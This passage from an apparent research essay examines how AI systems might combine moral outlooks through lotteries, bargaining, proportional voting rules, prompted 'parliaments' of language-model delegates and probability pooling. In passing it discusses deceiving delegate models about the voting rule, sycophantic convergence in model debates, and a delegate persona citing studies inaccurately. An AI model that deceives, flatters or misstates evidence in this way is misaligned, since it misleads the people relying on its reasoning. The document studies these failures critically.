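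Bargaining over both choices together selects that good combination. Leaving aside options that are worse for both outlooks, the worst score for each is −10. Measured from there, letting two die and reducing extinction risk gains each outlook 19 points, for a product of 361, while the lottery gains each 10, for a product of 100. In the trade, each outlook gives up 1 point on the choice that matters less to it and secures 19 points on the other. Newberry and Ord's delegates could reach the same result by exchanging votes.

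The credences can be unequal, and the formula still selects this package with certainty as long as each is at least 5%. Even the stronger outlook does better from the package than from the draw until its credence reaches 95%.

The trade works because the outlooks have different priorities. If both considered the two choices equally important, the package would score 0 for each, the same as the lottery's average. In general, when two outlooks disagree about two decisions, some trade is better for both than the draw if they also disagree about the decisions' relative importance, though they may have to trade chances of deciding instead of whole decisions.

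A compromise option can play the same role within a single decision, as silence did for the doctor, if both outlooks prefer it to the lottery.

### Small worlds, grand worlds and single prompts

Jenny's outlooks average 9 if she treats her two choices as one decision and 0 if she treats them as two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A small-world description of a decision leaves out the agent's other decisions, and a larger one includes some of them. The largest would be a plan for her whole life covering every contingency, which nobody could use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller description seems arbitrary, even though the bargained verdict depends on which one is used.

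They argue that maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this difficulty when the outlooks treat the decisions as separable. On the scale in the table, it selects the same package however Jenny divides the problem. But this advantage depends on fixing the scale beforehand. If she normalises each outlook's scores by range within each decision, both decisions are exact ties at equal credences, so her method no longer selects an option in either.

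Kaczmarek and colleagues reply with a principle they call decisionism, which says that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so the outlooks should bargain over both choices together, and the package is the only permissible option. The grandest world rarely applies, because nobody except perhaps a person close to death can decide on a plan for the rest of their life. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't define what makes an agent able to decide on a plan, and they are only cautiously optimistic about the reply.

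Decisionism gives a sensible answer for Jenny, but it makes the right action depend on how far ahead she can foresee her choices. If she learns about the donation a day after the first choice, then under the small-world bargain she tosses a coin to decide whether to kill someone, even though neither her credences nor the outlooks have changed. She could have avoided this by adopting a policy in advance, such as following common sense about killing and utilitarianism about large donations. People can adopt such policies, so decisionism may require far grander worlds than the example suggests.

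A language model that answers each prompt separately is at the opposite extreme. When it answers a question about killing, it usually has no record of the answers it gave about donations in other conversations, and it can't commit itself to future answers. So delegates who negotiate within one conversation can trade only over what that conversation contains. But a developer can set a policy for all conversations through training or written instructions. If we apply decisionism to the developer, the developer's options are whole policies, and the relevant world includes all the prompts the model is likely to receive.

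A policy of this kind requires the developer to forecast roughly how often each kind of question will come up. Suppose the utilitarian outlook decides every answer about donations and the common-sense outlook every answer about killing, with the same stakes per question as in Jenny's case. Compared with a 50:50 lottery, the common-sense outlook gains a lot on each question about killing and loses a little on each question about donations. If questions about donations are more than 19 times as common, it does worse overall than under the lottery. The outlooks could still trade if common sense kept some of the donation questions, but the developer would need the forecast to arrange that too.

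The same problem arises when developers train models on people's preferences. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that 60% of raters dislike emojis in a model's answers and 40% like them. If the majority decides each prompt separately, all of the training data will favour answers without emojis. Peters suggests keeping track of how each rater fares across prompts, so that emojis would win about 40% of the time. This requires datasets that link each judgement to the person who made it.

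### Repeating the lottery over many conversations

One defence of the lottery is that a model with millions of conversations doesn't need trades, because repeated draws already give each outlook its share. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, describes a rule of this kind, in which someone with 20% credence in Kantianism follows it in a randomly chosen 20% of cases. The post argues for the rule on the grounds that it is fair, easy to compute and free of fanaticism.

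The defence is right about averages. Over 10,000 conversations, an outlook with weight 0.1 will decide about 1,000, with roughly a 95% chance of deciding between 940 and 1,060. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the same defence of coin-tossing donors concerns coordination between people. That objection has less force here, since one developer chooses the policy behind all of a model's conversations.

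But repeating the lottery doesn't produce the gains from trade. If 10,000 people in Jenny's position each consult a model that draws an outlook at random, both outlooks will average close to 0 per person, when a trade would have given them 9. More conversations only make an average close to 0 more certain.

The forum post itself points out that the draw ignores stakes. In its example, one theory scores punching someone at 0.0002 and not punching them at 0.0001, while every other theory scores punching at 0 and not punching at 1,000. If the draw selects the first theory, you throw the punch. A commenter replied that theories could avoid this by trading votes across decisions.

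Averages are even less useful when an action is irreversible. Suppose an AI agent manages a nature reserve and could, on any day, wipe out a parasite species that causes its hosts great suffering. An outlook with weight 0.1 favours doing it, and the other outlooks condemn it. If the agent draws a new outlook every day, the chance that the species is extinct passes 50% on the seventh day and reaches about 96% after thirty. With a weight of only 0.01, the chance is still 63% after a hundred days.

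In a repeated lottery, the supporters of extinction need to win only one draw, so the outlooks don't get proportional influence over an irreversible act. If the agent draws once and keeps to the result, the chance of extinction falls back to 10%, which may still be far too high.

Bargaining can remove this risk if the outlooks have other matters to settle. Suppose the agent also faces 100 ordinary decisions, each worth 1 point to whichever outlook gets its way. Saving the species is worth 50 points to the larger outlook, and wiping it out is worth 5 to the smaller one. If the agent draws an outlook once for each decision, the smaller outlook expects 10.5 points and the larger one 135. If the smaller outlook instead gives up its chance to wipe out the species in exchange for settling 11 of the ordinary decisions, it gets 11 points and the larger one gets 139. Both outlooks gain, and the species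 is safe.

Newberry and Ord's proposal of telling the delegates that a lottery will decide and then counting their votes instead would also save the species. The commenter on the forum post finds this too ad hoc and thinks it gives up much of the appeal of random voting.

### Taking turns without chance

Outlooks can also share decisions over time without any random draw. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study a rule based on a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for elections to the Swedish parliament. They suggest that such rules could replace a moral parliament's bargaining, which is hard to make precise.

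In each round, every voter approves one or more options. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among voters who approve the winning option. Voters who have often had their way carry heavy loads, and this counts against their next choice. For each option c, the rule calculates

s_c = the smallest value of (total load of group S + 1) / (number of voters in S)

where S can be any group of voters who approve c. The option with the lowest s_c wins, and each voter in its group then carries a load of s_c.

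Suppose the doctor sees five patients in turn and must lie or tell the full truth to each one. Three delegates represent comfort and two represent duty.

| Patient | Comfort delegates' load if she lies | Duty delegates' load if she tells the truth | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Lie |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Truth |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Lie |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie, broken in favour of the lie |
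| 5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Truth |

She lies to three patients and tells two the truth, which matches the delegates' shares exactly. Five separate random draws would produce this split only 35% of the time, and 8% of the time none of them would select the duty outlook.

The rule can also select a compromise. Suppose she could stay silent with the third patient, and all five delegates approve of that. Their loads so far add up to 2, so s_c for silence is (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Silence wins because this is lower than the 0.67 for lying. An option that everyone approves can lose only in a tie, because the delegates who approve a rival option also approve this one and could take on its load instead.

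Chandak and colleagues prove that if 30% of voters agree on some option in every round, then at least 30% of the decisions, rounded down to a whole number, have the approval of someone in that group. The rule guarantees this without using information about future rounds, but it can miss joint gains as a result. In one of their examples, five of seven voters always approve the same option. The other two agree with each other in the first two rounds and with nobody in the remaining five. The rule gives the five voters their option in the first five rounds, then gives the other two one decision each. If the two had won the first two rounds instead, each would have approved two decisions rather than one, and the five would have done just as well.

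A more serious limitation is that the rule ignores how important each decision is. Suppose Jenny's two outlooks have one delegate each, and they tie in the first vote, which is on the killing. If a coin toss breaks the tie in favour of common sense, the utilitarian delegate wins the next vote, on the donation, and both outlooks score 9. If the toss goes the other way, common sense wins the donation vote and both score −9. The average is 0, the same as with the lottery. The utilitarian delegate could avoid the −9 result by abstaining from the first vote, which would keep its load at zero for the second, but only if it knew the second vote was coming. Chandak and colleagues mention weighting decisions by importance as a possible extension.

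Even without weights, the rule does better than simple rotation in their simulations, which covered 50 rounds of voting by 20 or 50 voters, with 1,000 trials for each setting. Under rotation, voters took turns choosing an option they approved, which is close to random dictatorship without the chance. Rotation had the lowest average satisfaction of the rules compared in every setting, partly because each voter chose among their approved options without considering which ones others liked.

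Chandak and colleagues also tested their rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable crash. They trained a separate model of people's preferences for each of 197 countries and had these models vote in 100 rounds, each with 100 options chosen because the countries disagreed about them. Each country's model approved only its favourite option. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from every country.

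The single model chose the option with the most approvals in 84% of rounds. Phragmén's rule and the other rules designed to share decisions produced much less inequality between countries and left the less satisfied countries better off. Training one model on everybody's answers therefore mostly reproduced the choices of the largest bloc rather than blending views in proportion, even though every country had supplied the same number of answers.

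The benefit depends on strong disagreement. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, compared five rules on Moral Machine data from 137 people. The participants' preferences were so similar that even the least satisfied person agreed with about 81% of the pairwise rankings under every rule. The rules' results diverged only when the researchers kept just the two features people disagreed on most. Ordinary averaging of preferences then gave someone only 0.4 times their proportional share of agreement.

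Phragmén's rule needs a running record of loads, which a developer would have to store elsewhere for a model that answers separate prompts. Baharav and colleagues show that a fixed rule can achieve proportional shares without memory or chance. In their model, people rank options by adding up weighted features, and each person's weights define a direction in space. If 60% of people have one direction and 40% have the opposite one, the ordinary average points the same way as the majority, which then wins every comparison. Their angular mean instead minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's directions. It lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the options vary equally in all directions, the majority agrees with the rule on 60% of comparisons and the minority on 40%.

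This example also shows how a rule can achieve proportional shares without any trade. A direction 72 degrees from the majority's gives most of its weight to a feature that neither side cares about, so that feature settles many comparisons as arbitrarily as a coin toss would. The minority gets its 40%, but mainly in comparisons where little is at stake for either side. Baharav and colleagues also prove that no fixed rule of this type can guarantee proportional shares within each batch of options, though the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

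### What the lottery keeps

Gibbard showed that random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to misreport their ranking, but Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in their setting is strategy-proof. Under Phragmén's rule, for example, a delegate who expects a compromise to win can withhold approval from it. The delegate then gets the compromise without carrying any of the load placed on its supporters, which can tip a later close vote in the delegate's favour.

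The lottery also takes little computation, since it needs only one answer from one model, with no negotiation, stored record or forecast of future prompts. Peters estimates that combining n models takes at least n times as much computation as running one, and possibly far more if every round of voting requires a new call to each model. For a harmless question on which the outlooks have little to trade, the gain from negotiating may not justify the extra computation.

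A lottery also preserves variety. If a developer adopts the trade from Jenny's case as a policy, the model never gives the utilitarian answer about killing, however many people ask. With random draws, people who compared answers would find each outlook represented roughly in proportion to its weight. But someone who asks only once may not realise that the next person could get the opposite advice. *resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* notes that an agent who randomises looks inconsistent to others and may be harder to coordinate with. A developer who wants both variety and consistency could have the model give the negotiated answer and explain what the other outlooks would have recommended.

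## Building a parliament from prompted language models

The most literal way to produce a negotiated answer is to prompt several copies of a language model to speak for different moral outlooks, let them talk, and combine their votes. Unlike a formula, delegates that write text can propose options nobody listed beforehand, such as a fourth dish for Kira. But they may misrepresent their outlooks, overlook good deals, or change their positions for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

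### Delegates who rewrite one another's answers

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) proposed an early design in which each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's outlook, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores any answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the outlook.

Their main example has a deontologist, who judges acts by duties, a utilitarian, and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. Each writes an answer, which the other two then rewrite in turn. In one illustration, twenty people on a desert island have too little food. The utilitarian would distribute food according to what each person can contribute to the group. The virtue ethicist adds that people should donate anything they don't need, and the deontologist makes the donation a moral obligation.

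The evaluators score the three rewritten answers, and the answer A with the highest weighted total wins:

S(A) = Σ w_j s_j(A)

Here w_j is the weight of outlook j and s_j(A) is its evaluator's score. The modifiers would learn by reinforcement to raise both their own evaluator's score and the total. A modifier would also get a bonus for writing the highest-scoring version, but only if its own evaluator rated that version above a threshold. The threshold is meant to stop the modifier from becoming a "people pleaser" that abandons its outlook.

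The final step maximises expected choiceworthiness instead of bargaining, and it treats the evaluators' scores as a common scale. Ouwerx and colleagues, however, list that method as a rival that is difficult to automate. With weights of 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for duty, the doctor would always lie. Any compromise has to come from the rewriting, and it is chosen only if it raises the weighted total. To make this step a bargain, the designers would have to replace the total with the Nash formula and choose a disagreement point.

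Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 questions with answers, each with three human scores, one per outlook. The models then scored 20 new answers in the same way. For comparison, the same models gave each new answer a single moral score without seeing any examples. The table gives the sum of squared errors over all 60 human scores.

| Model | One score, no examples | Three scores, 40 examples | Reduction |
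| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64% |

With three scores and examples, the typical error was between 0.22 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But comparing this with the error from a single score was unfair, because one number can't match three different ones. For example, one test answer was that you should be honest even when a lie would hurt nobody. People scored it 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best possible single score, 0.63, still has a total squared error of 0.45. The 40 examples may explain much of the remaining improvement. Nobody tested whether passing answers round the circle produces good compromises.

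### Debates that change the delegates' minds

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, ran complete debates with a system called ADEPT. It prompts OpenAI's o3 model to play six personas, who make opening statements, reply to one another and vote by secret ballot. They had to choose a rule for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients:

- Reassess: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its user gets much worse.
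- Tie-break lottery: rank patients by their chance of survival and settle ties with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and front-line health staff.
- Allocate once: never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
- Essential workers: add points for people in essential jobs.

Four personas took part in both debates, and Zohny replaced the other two between them.

| Persona | Vote in first debate | Vote in second debate |
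| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassess | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Allocate once |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | absent |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | absent |
| Deontologist | absent | Allocate once |
| Legal adviser | absent | Tie-break lottery |

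The tie-break lottery won by four votes to two with both panels, but three of the four returning personas switched their votes. Zohny counts four changed positions in the abstract. The new members may not have caused these switches. Zohny ran each debate only once, at a sampling setting that produces some variation, so a second run with the first panel might have changed votes too.

A delegate who trades votes in bargaining keeps its outlook's ranking, but the consequentialist changed its ranking in debate and got nothing in return. In the first debate, it estimated that reassessing patients would save six to nine more lives than fixed allocation. In the second, it also counted lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff against reassessment, and these reversed its verdict. Zohny calls this reasoning "adaptively convenient".

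The personas also couldn't vote for a compromise of their own, because the ballot listed only the four original rules. This excluded the nurse's proposal of a mixed rule, under which each patient would keep a ventilator for a trial of five to seven days.

Discussion can shift moral verdicts even when the participants don't represent different outlooks. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good in a set of moral dilemmas. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, and members of groups of two or three identical copies rated them after up to six rounds of discussion. In dilemmas about direct harm, such as pushing a person to save five others, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high after discussion. Ratings didn't change significantly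 in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. The shift was largest for Gemma 3, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

Groups of people also become more utilitarian, which earlier research had traced to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that some of the models instead gave less weight to moral norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

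The direction of the shift varies. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), models judged difficult cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. Single models leaned towards calling an action or excuse acceptable, while groups leaned towards calling it unacceptable. Little disagreement remained by the end of the discussions, which the paper attributes to sycophancy.

A developer therefore can't correct for the effect of discussion by subtracting a fixed utilitarian bias. A better check is to run the same discussion with identical delegates. If their verdict changes, some of the change seen in a parliament with different outlooks probably isn't caused by the outlooks or their weights.

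### Replacing the debate with a mediator or a calculation

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, helps groups of people who disagree about political questions write a joint statement without debating directly. Each person first writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule uses these predictions to select a draft. The participants criticise it, the first model writes new drafts in response, and the group votes again. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator.

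A developer could run the same cycle with models prompted to represent moral outlooks in place of people, but would lose people's ability to say when a draft misrepresents them, which is an important safeguard. A model prompted to argue as a utilitarian has no independent way to check what utilitarianism implies. A statement can also win everyone's approval by leaving the decision open. The models representing the doctor's two outlooks could both endorse "the patient's dignity matters", and she still wouldn't know whether to lie.

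Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool uses calculation instead of talking delegates. The user decides how many seats each outlook gets. The program uses numerical ratings to calculate how good each charitable project is according to each outlook, then applies a rule the user selects, such as a vote or Nash bargaining. The same inputs always give the same answer, so the user can change one input and see exactly how the answer changes. But the tool can't propose a project that isn't on its list.

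Combining the two approaches would make sense. Language models could suggest options and estimate how each outlook would score them, and an ordinary program could calculate the bargaining outcome. This removes persuasion and threats, and gives the developer a table of scores that other people can check. The models must still represent the outlooks accurately, because the result depends on their scores.

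### Whether delegates represent their outlooks

Prompting a model to be a utilitarian doesn't guarantee that it will apply utilitarianism consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three models to reason within one school of ethics at a time. They wrote three versions of the question for each scenario, translated the answers into formal logic using both AI agents and human annotators, and looked for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the school and scenario.

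The upper figure probably overstates the problem for current systems. All three models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and the translation could have introduced contradictions. The three versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may have been justified. Still, a delegate whose ranking changes with the wording can't bargain reliably, because it may give up something in one message that it treats as essential in the next.

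A second experiment scored delegates numerically against their assigned outlooks. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran 600 debates about dividing hospital resources among eight patients. One agent consulted texts about an assigned ethical framework, while its opponent either had no framework or was prompted to discriminate against certain groups. The utilitarian measure multiplied each patient's chance of survival by the share of that patient's needs that the allocation met, then added up the results. Against opponents with no framework, the prioritarian agent, which was supposed to give extra weight to disadvantaged patients, scored 5.54 on this measure, while the utilitarian agent scored 5.17. The prioritarian agent also beat the Rawlsian agent at the Rawlsian goal of helping the worst-off patient, by 0.743 to 0.668.

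On these numbers, a utilitarian would do better to send the prioritarian delegate. But this may partly reflect the measure, which counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource. An agent scores well if it spreads medicine thinly over everybody, even if nobody gets enough, and badly if it concentrates medicine where it saves the most lives. The totals are also hard to explain, because Chaki and colleagues describe drawing survival chances uniformly between 0 and 1, so the measure couldn't average much above 4 for eight patients. The experiment is a reason to test delegates before using them, but it is weak evidence about how far they depart from the outlooks they represent.

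Asking a delegate whether it agrees with its outlook's principles isn't a good test either. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), the base model agreed with 93% of the statements typical of virtue ethics without any training on an ethical framework. Most people would agree with many of them too. A delegate should instead rank the options in cases where the outlooks disagree, before and after the discussion. If its ranking changes without new factual information, the debate has changed the delegate rather than produced a deal.

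Delegates also need to get their facts right. Zohny found that ADEPT's care ethicist cited studies inaccurately to support claims about moral distress and public confidence. A false claim can win votes in a debate, and the other delegates may repeat it.

### Whether delegates find good deals

Even faithful delegates gain nothing over the lottery if they can't find trades. Most evidence about this skill comes from commerce. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, had models negotiate 160 purchases and rentals in which each side had private priorities. The models could bargain over the price and over other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so to increase the total gain they had to set each of the other terms to suit the side that cared more about it, much as Jenny's outlooks each gave way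 on the choice that mattered less to them.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models nearly always reached a deal, but on average their deals produced only 57 to 67% of the largest possible joint gain. No model had more than 8.9% of its deals both close to that maximum and reasonably even (split no more unequally than about 72 to 28). Scores were lower in markets with several buyers or sellers, which is worrying for parliaments with many outlooks. These models have since had successors, which may bargain better.

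Results are better in some simpler settings. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available gain. But they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and subtracting the cost of delay reduced the gain they realised to 66.2%. A moral parliament could usually tolerate a few extra rounds, because they would use more computation but wouldn't lose sales.

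Mediocre bargaining can beat a random draw if failed talks end in that draw and delegates reject every deal that is worse for their outlooks. Each of Jenny's outlooks averages 0 under the draw and 9 under the best trade. If delegates found that trade only a third of the time and otherwise used the draw, each outlook would average 3. Missing a good deal is therefore less harmful than accepting a bad one. Ali's Qwen3 representatives, which had a veto, missed many good deals but accepted no bad ones.

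A neutral model could look for deals in the delegates' place. Yang and Nyarko tested this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the two sides separately and proposed a new contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Pairs adopted the new contract 87% of the time. These participants rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had negotiated without the mediator. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the pairs had overlooked.

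This works partly because people can reveal their priorities more safely after they have settled the price. A buyer with an urgent deadline can mention it to the mediator without paying more. In a moral parliament, the mediator would have to act before any random draw. If the draw had already chosen Jenny's utilitarian outlook, that outlook would have 10 points and would refuse a package worth 9. Before the draw, its expected score is 0, so it should accept the package.

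### Making the weights count

ADEPT gives each persona one vote, so a developer can change an outlook's weight only by changing the panel. The developer could give delegates unequal votes instead, but this wouldn't control their influence during the discussion. Zohny suspects that the legal adviser's arguments helped to sway the nurse and the consequentialist. If so, a delegate with a sixth of the votes affected half of them. In *Automated Parliaments*, a delegate with a weight of 0.01 would rewrite as many answers as one with a weight of 0.9, and their weights would affect only the final total.

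Weights can also represent the wrong thing. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines moral scores from several models and gives more influence to the ones it estimates to be more reliable. This may be sensible when all the models are estimating the same quantity. Applied to moral outlooks, it could treat a minority that consistently disagrees with the rest as unreliable and give it less influence.

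*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) tries to make weights exact by adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. A user might request 0.7 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for deontology. The paper compares these weights with how likely the model is to name each framework as the basis for its answer, and reports a good match in three small, older models. But exact weights in this sense don't produce a compromise, because a model that appeals to utilitarianism with probability 0.7 is doing what a random draw would do. The measure also records only which framework the model names, not which action it recommends.

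A developer can test what the weights do by varying them gradually and recording how often each option wins. In the doctor's case, under a random draw, the chance that she lies rises linearly with the weight on comfort, while Nash bargaining with the disagreement point at zero has her stay silent over the whole middle range. If a parliament of language models gives the same answer at weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the weights in its prompts aren't affecting its decision.

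### One base model in every seat

Six personas played by the same model aren't independent advisers. If o3 overestimates how many patients a rule will save, all six of ADEPT's personas may make the same mistake. If six estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent estimates would.

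Sharing factual beliefs needn't harm bargaining if those beliefs are accurate. Delegates need to want different things, but they can still agree on the facts. Shared moral leanings are a greater danger because they can override the assigned outlooks. Zohny suggests that the tie-break lottery may have won both debates partly because o3 favours options that seem fair and uncontroversial. If so, tallying four votes out of six would mean counting the same leaning several times.

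Using different base models would make shared errors less likely, but some outlooks would have better negotiators. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which several older models bargained for the same camera, which the seller first offered at $550. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average and Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $481. If one of these models represented duty and the other comfort, the result would partly reflect this difference in skill. Developers could reduce the problem by rotating models among the outlooks and averaging the results.

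The order of speaking can also matter. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. In one debate format from *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the second model reads the first one's verdict before giving its own, and the debate stops once they agree. Collecting private verdicts before the debate would at least show which delegates changed their verdicts.

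### Telling delegates that a lottery will decide

With real models as delegates, the as-if-lottery device would require a developer to tell them something false about how the vote is decided. *Automated Parliaments* adopts this device. Its delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will select the answer, but the answer with the highest weighted total wins.

Training would work against this belief. The modifiers get their bonus when their version has the highest total, so they would learn to write versions that score well under the actual rule, whatever rule their instructions described. Delegates that are only prompted might recognise the device from philosophy papers in their training data. Publishing the design would make this more likely for later models.

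The deception is probably unnecessary. A developer can tell the delegates openly that the most popular option will win and instruct them to accept a compromise only if their outlook prefers it to a weighted lottery over everyone's favourites. This gives them the same standard for judging offers as the deception does, though the developer would need to test whether models follow it as consistently. The developer could instead run a real lottery and accept that an unpopular option will sometimes win.

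### How to compare a parliament with a random draw

No published experiment seems to compare negotiated answers with answers from one randomly drawn persona. In the closest study, *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by having two copies with opposing personas negotiate over 1,100 invented dilemmas. In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends persuading the client to come forward voluntarily.

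An AI judge compared this model with one trained on ordinary questions without negotiating. It rated the negotiation-trained model's way of resolving conflicts as better in 68 to 73% of comparisons. But both models negotiated before giving their answers, so the experiment compares two ways of training negotiators. The judging criterion also favored answers that reconciled the two personas, so a persona speaking only for itself would almost inevitably do badly.

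A direct test would use the same base model and the same persona prompts for both methods. Some cases should contain several decisions whose importance differs between outlooks, as in Jenny's example, and others should offer only two options with nothing to trade. People who hold each outlook, or specialists in it, would score the answers without knowing which method produced them. They would need to rate whole sets of decisions, because rating each decision separately would hide the trades.

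The researchers could calculate the draw's expected score for each outlook without running the draw thousands of times. They would have every persona answer each case, then average each outlook's scores for those answers using the personas' weights. Subtracting this average from the same outlook's score for the negotiated answer would show how much that outlook gains. The parliament beats the draw if every outlook gains. A higher total wouldn't be enough, since it could come from a large gain for one outlook at another's expense.

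In the two-option cases, a parliament that votes by proportional chances should choose each option as often as the random draw does. If it favours one outlook more than that outlook's weight warrants, the discussion or the base model is affecting the result. Repeating the test with several sets of weights, and with identical delegates, would help separate these causes.

The test also needs to compare the parliament with a simpler method. ADEPT makes 18 calls to the model for each decision, since six personas each speak twice and then vote, while a random draw needs one. A single prompt could describe all the outlooks and their weights and ask for the best compromise, with as much computation for reasoning as the parliament uses. If the answers were as good for every outlook, the developer could get a compromise without simulating delegates.

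## Combining outlooks while the text is being generated

A parliament of prompted models exchanges finished messages, but a program can also combine models while they generate text. A developer prompts or fine-tunes one model for each moral outlook and gives them all the same question. The program reads the probabilities the models assign to possible replies, merges them into one distribution and samples the answer from it. It treats each model's probabilities as a record of what that model's outlook favours, so nobody has to write down scores for any outlook.

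### Three ways to merge the same probabilities

Suppose the doctor consults two equally weighted models, one prompted for the comfort outlook and one for the duty outlook. Each model has only three possible replies: tell the comforting lie, stay silent unless asked, or tell the full truth.

| Reply | Comfort model | Duty model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
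| Lie | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Silence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Full truth | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The linear pool is the weighted average of the two distributions, so sampling from it is the familiar lottery over outlooks.

The logarithmic pool raises each model's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to one. With weights of one half, silence gets √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30, while the lie and the truth each get √(0.69 × 0.01) = 0.083. Dividing by the total of 0.466 gives silence about 64%. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains the product without exponents as the chance that all the models draw the same text at once. If the doctor's two models drew replies independently and she kept only the draws that matched, 87% of them would be silence, compared with 64%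 when the exponents are included.

Each pool is the distribution closest to the models' own, but they measure closeness differently. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

which is large when p often produces texts that q makes very unlikely. As *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) sets out, the linear pool minimises the average of KL(π_i‖p), where π_i is the model for outlook i. It therefore keeps a place for anything that some outlook would write. The logarithmic pool minimises Σ w_i KL(p‖π_i), so it avoids texts that some outlook would almost never write. Collecting terms shows why:

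Σ w_i KL(p‖π_i) = KL(p‖p*) − log Z

Here p* is the logarithmic pool and Z is the total before rescaling, which is 0.466 in the example. The first term on the right is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only minimum.

This gives an outlook with little weight nearly a veto. If a model with weight 0.1 assigns a reply a probability of 10⁻³⁰, it cuts that reply's share of the pool by a factor of a thousand, and a probability of zero removes the reply altogether. An outlook's influence depends on both its weight and how extreme its model's probabilities are.

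The third method chooses a lottery over complete replies. A lottery's score for each outlook is the average probability that the outlook's model gives to the reply drawn, and the method picks the lottery with the largest product of scores. This is the Nash formula with probability as utility and the disagreement point at zero. A coin toss between the lie and the truth scores (0.69 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.35 for each outlook, while silence scores 0.30 for each, so the chosen lottery gives silence zero probability. Random dictatorship would produce the same result if it always used the reply that the drawn outlook's model rates most probable.

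If both models raise silence to 0.40 and lower their favourites to 0.59, the coin toss averages 0.30 under each model. This is less than the 0.40 for silence, so Nash welfare selects silence outright. In a symmetrical case like this one, Nash welfare switches to silence when silence exceeds one third in both models. The same change raises silence only from 64% to 72% in the logarithmic pool and from 30% to 40% in the linear pool.

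The logarithmic pool also uses a product, so it looks like bargaining, but the two rules put the logarithm in different places:

Nash welfare maximises Σ w_i log(Σ_x p(x) π_i(x))

The logarithmic pool maximises Σ_x p(x) Σ w_i log π_i(x) + H(p)

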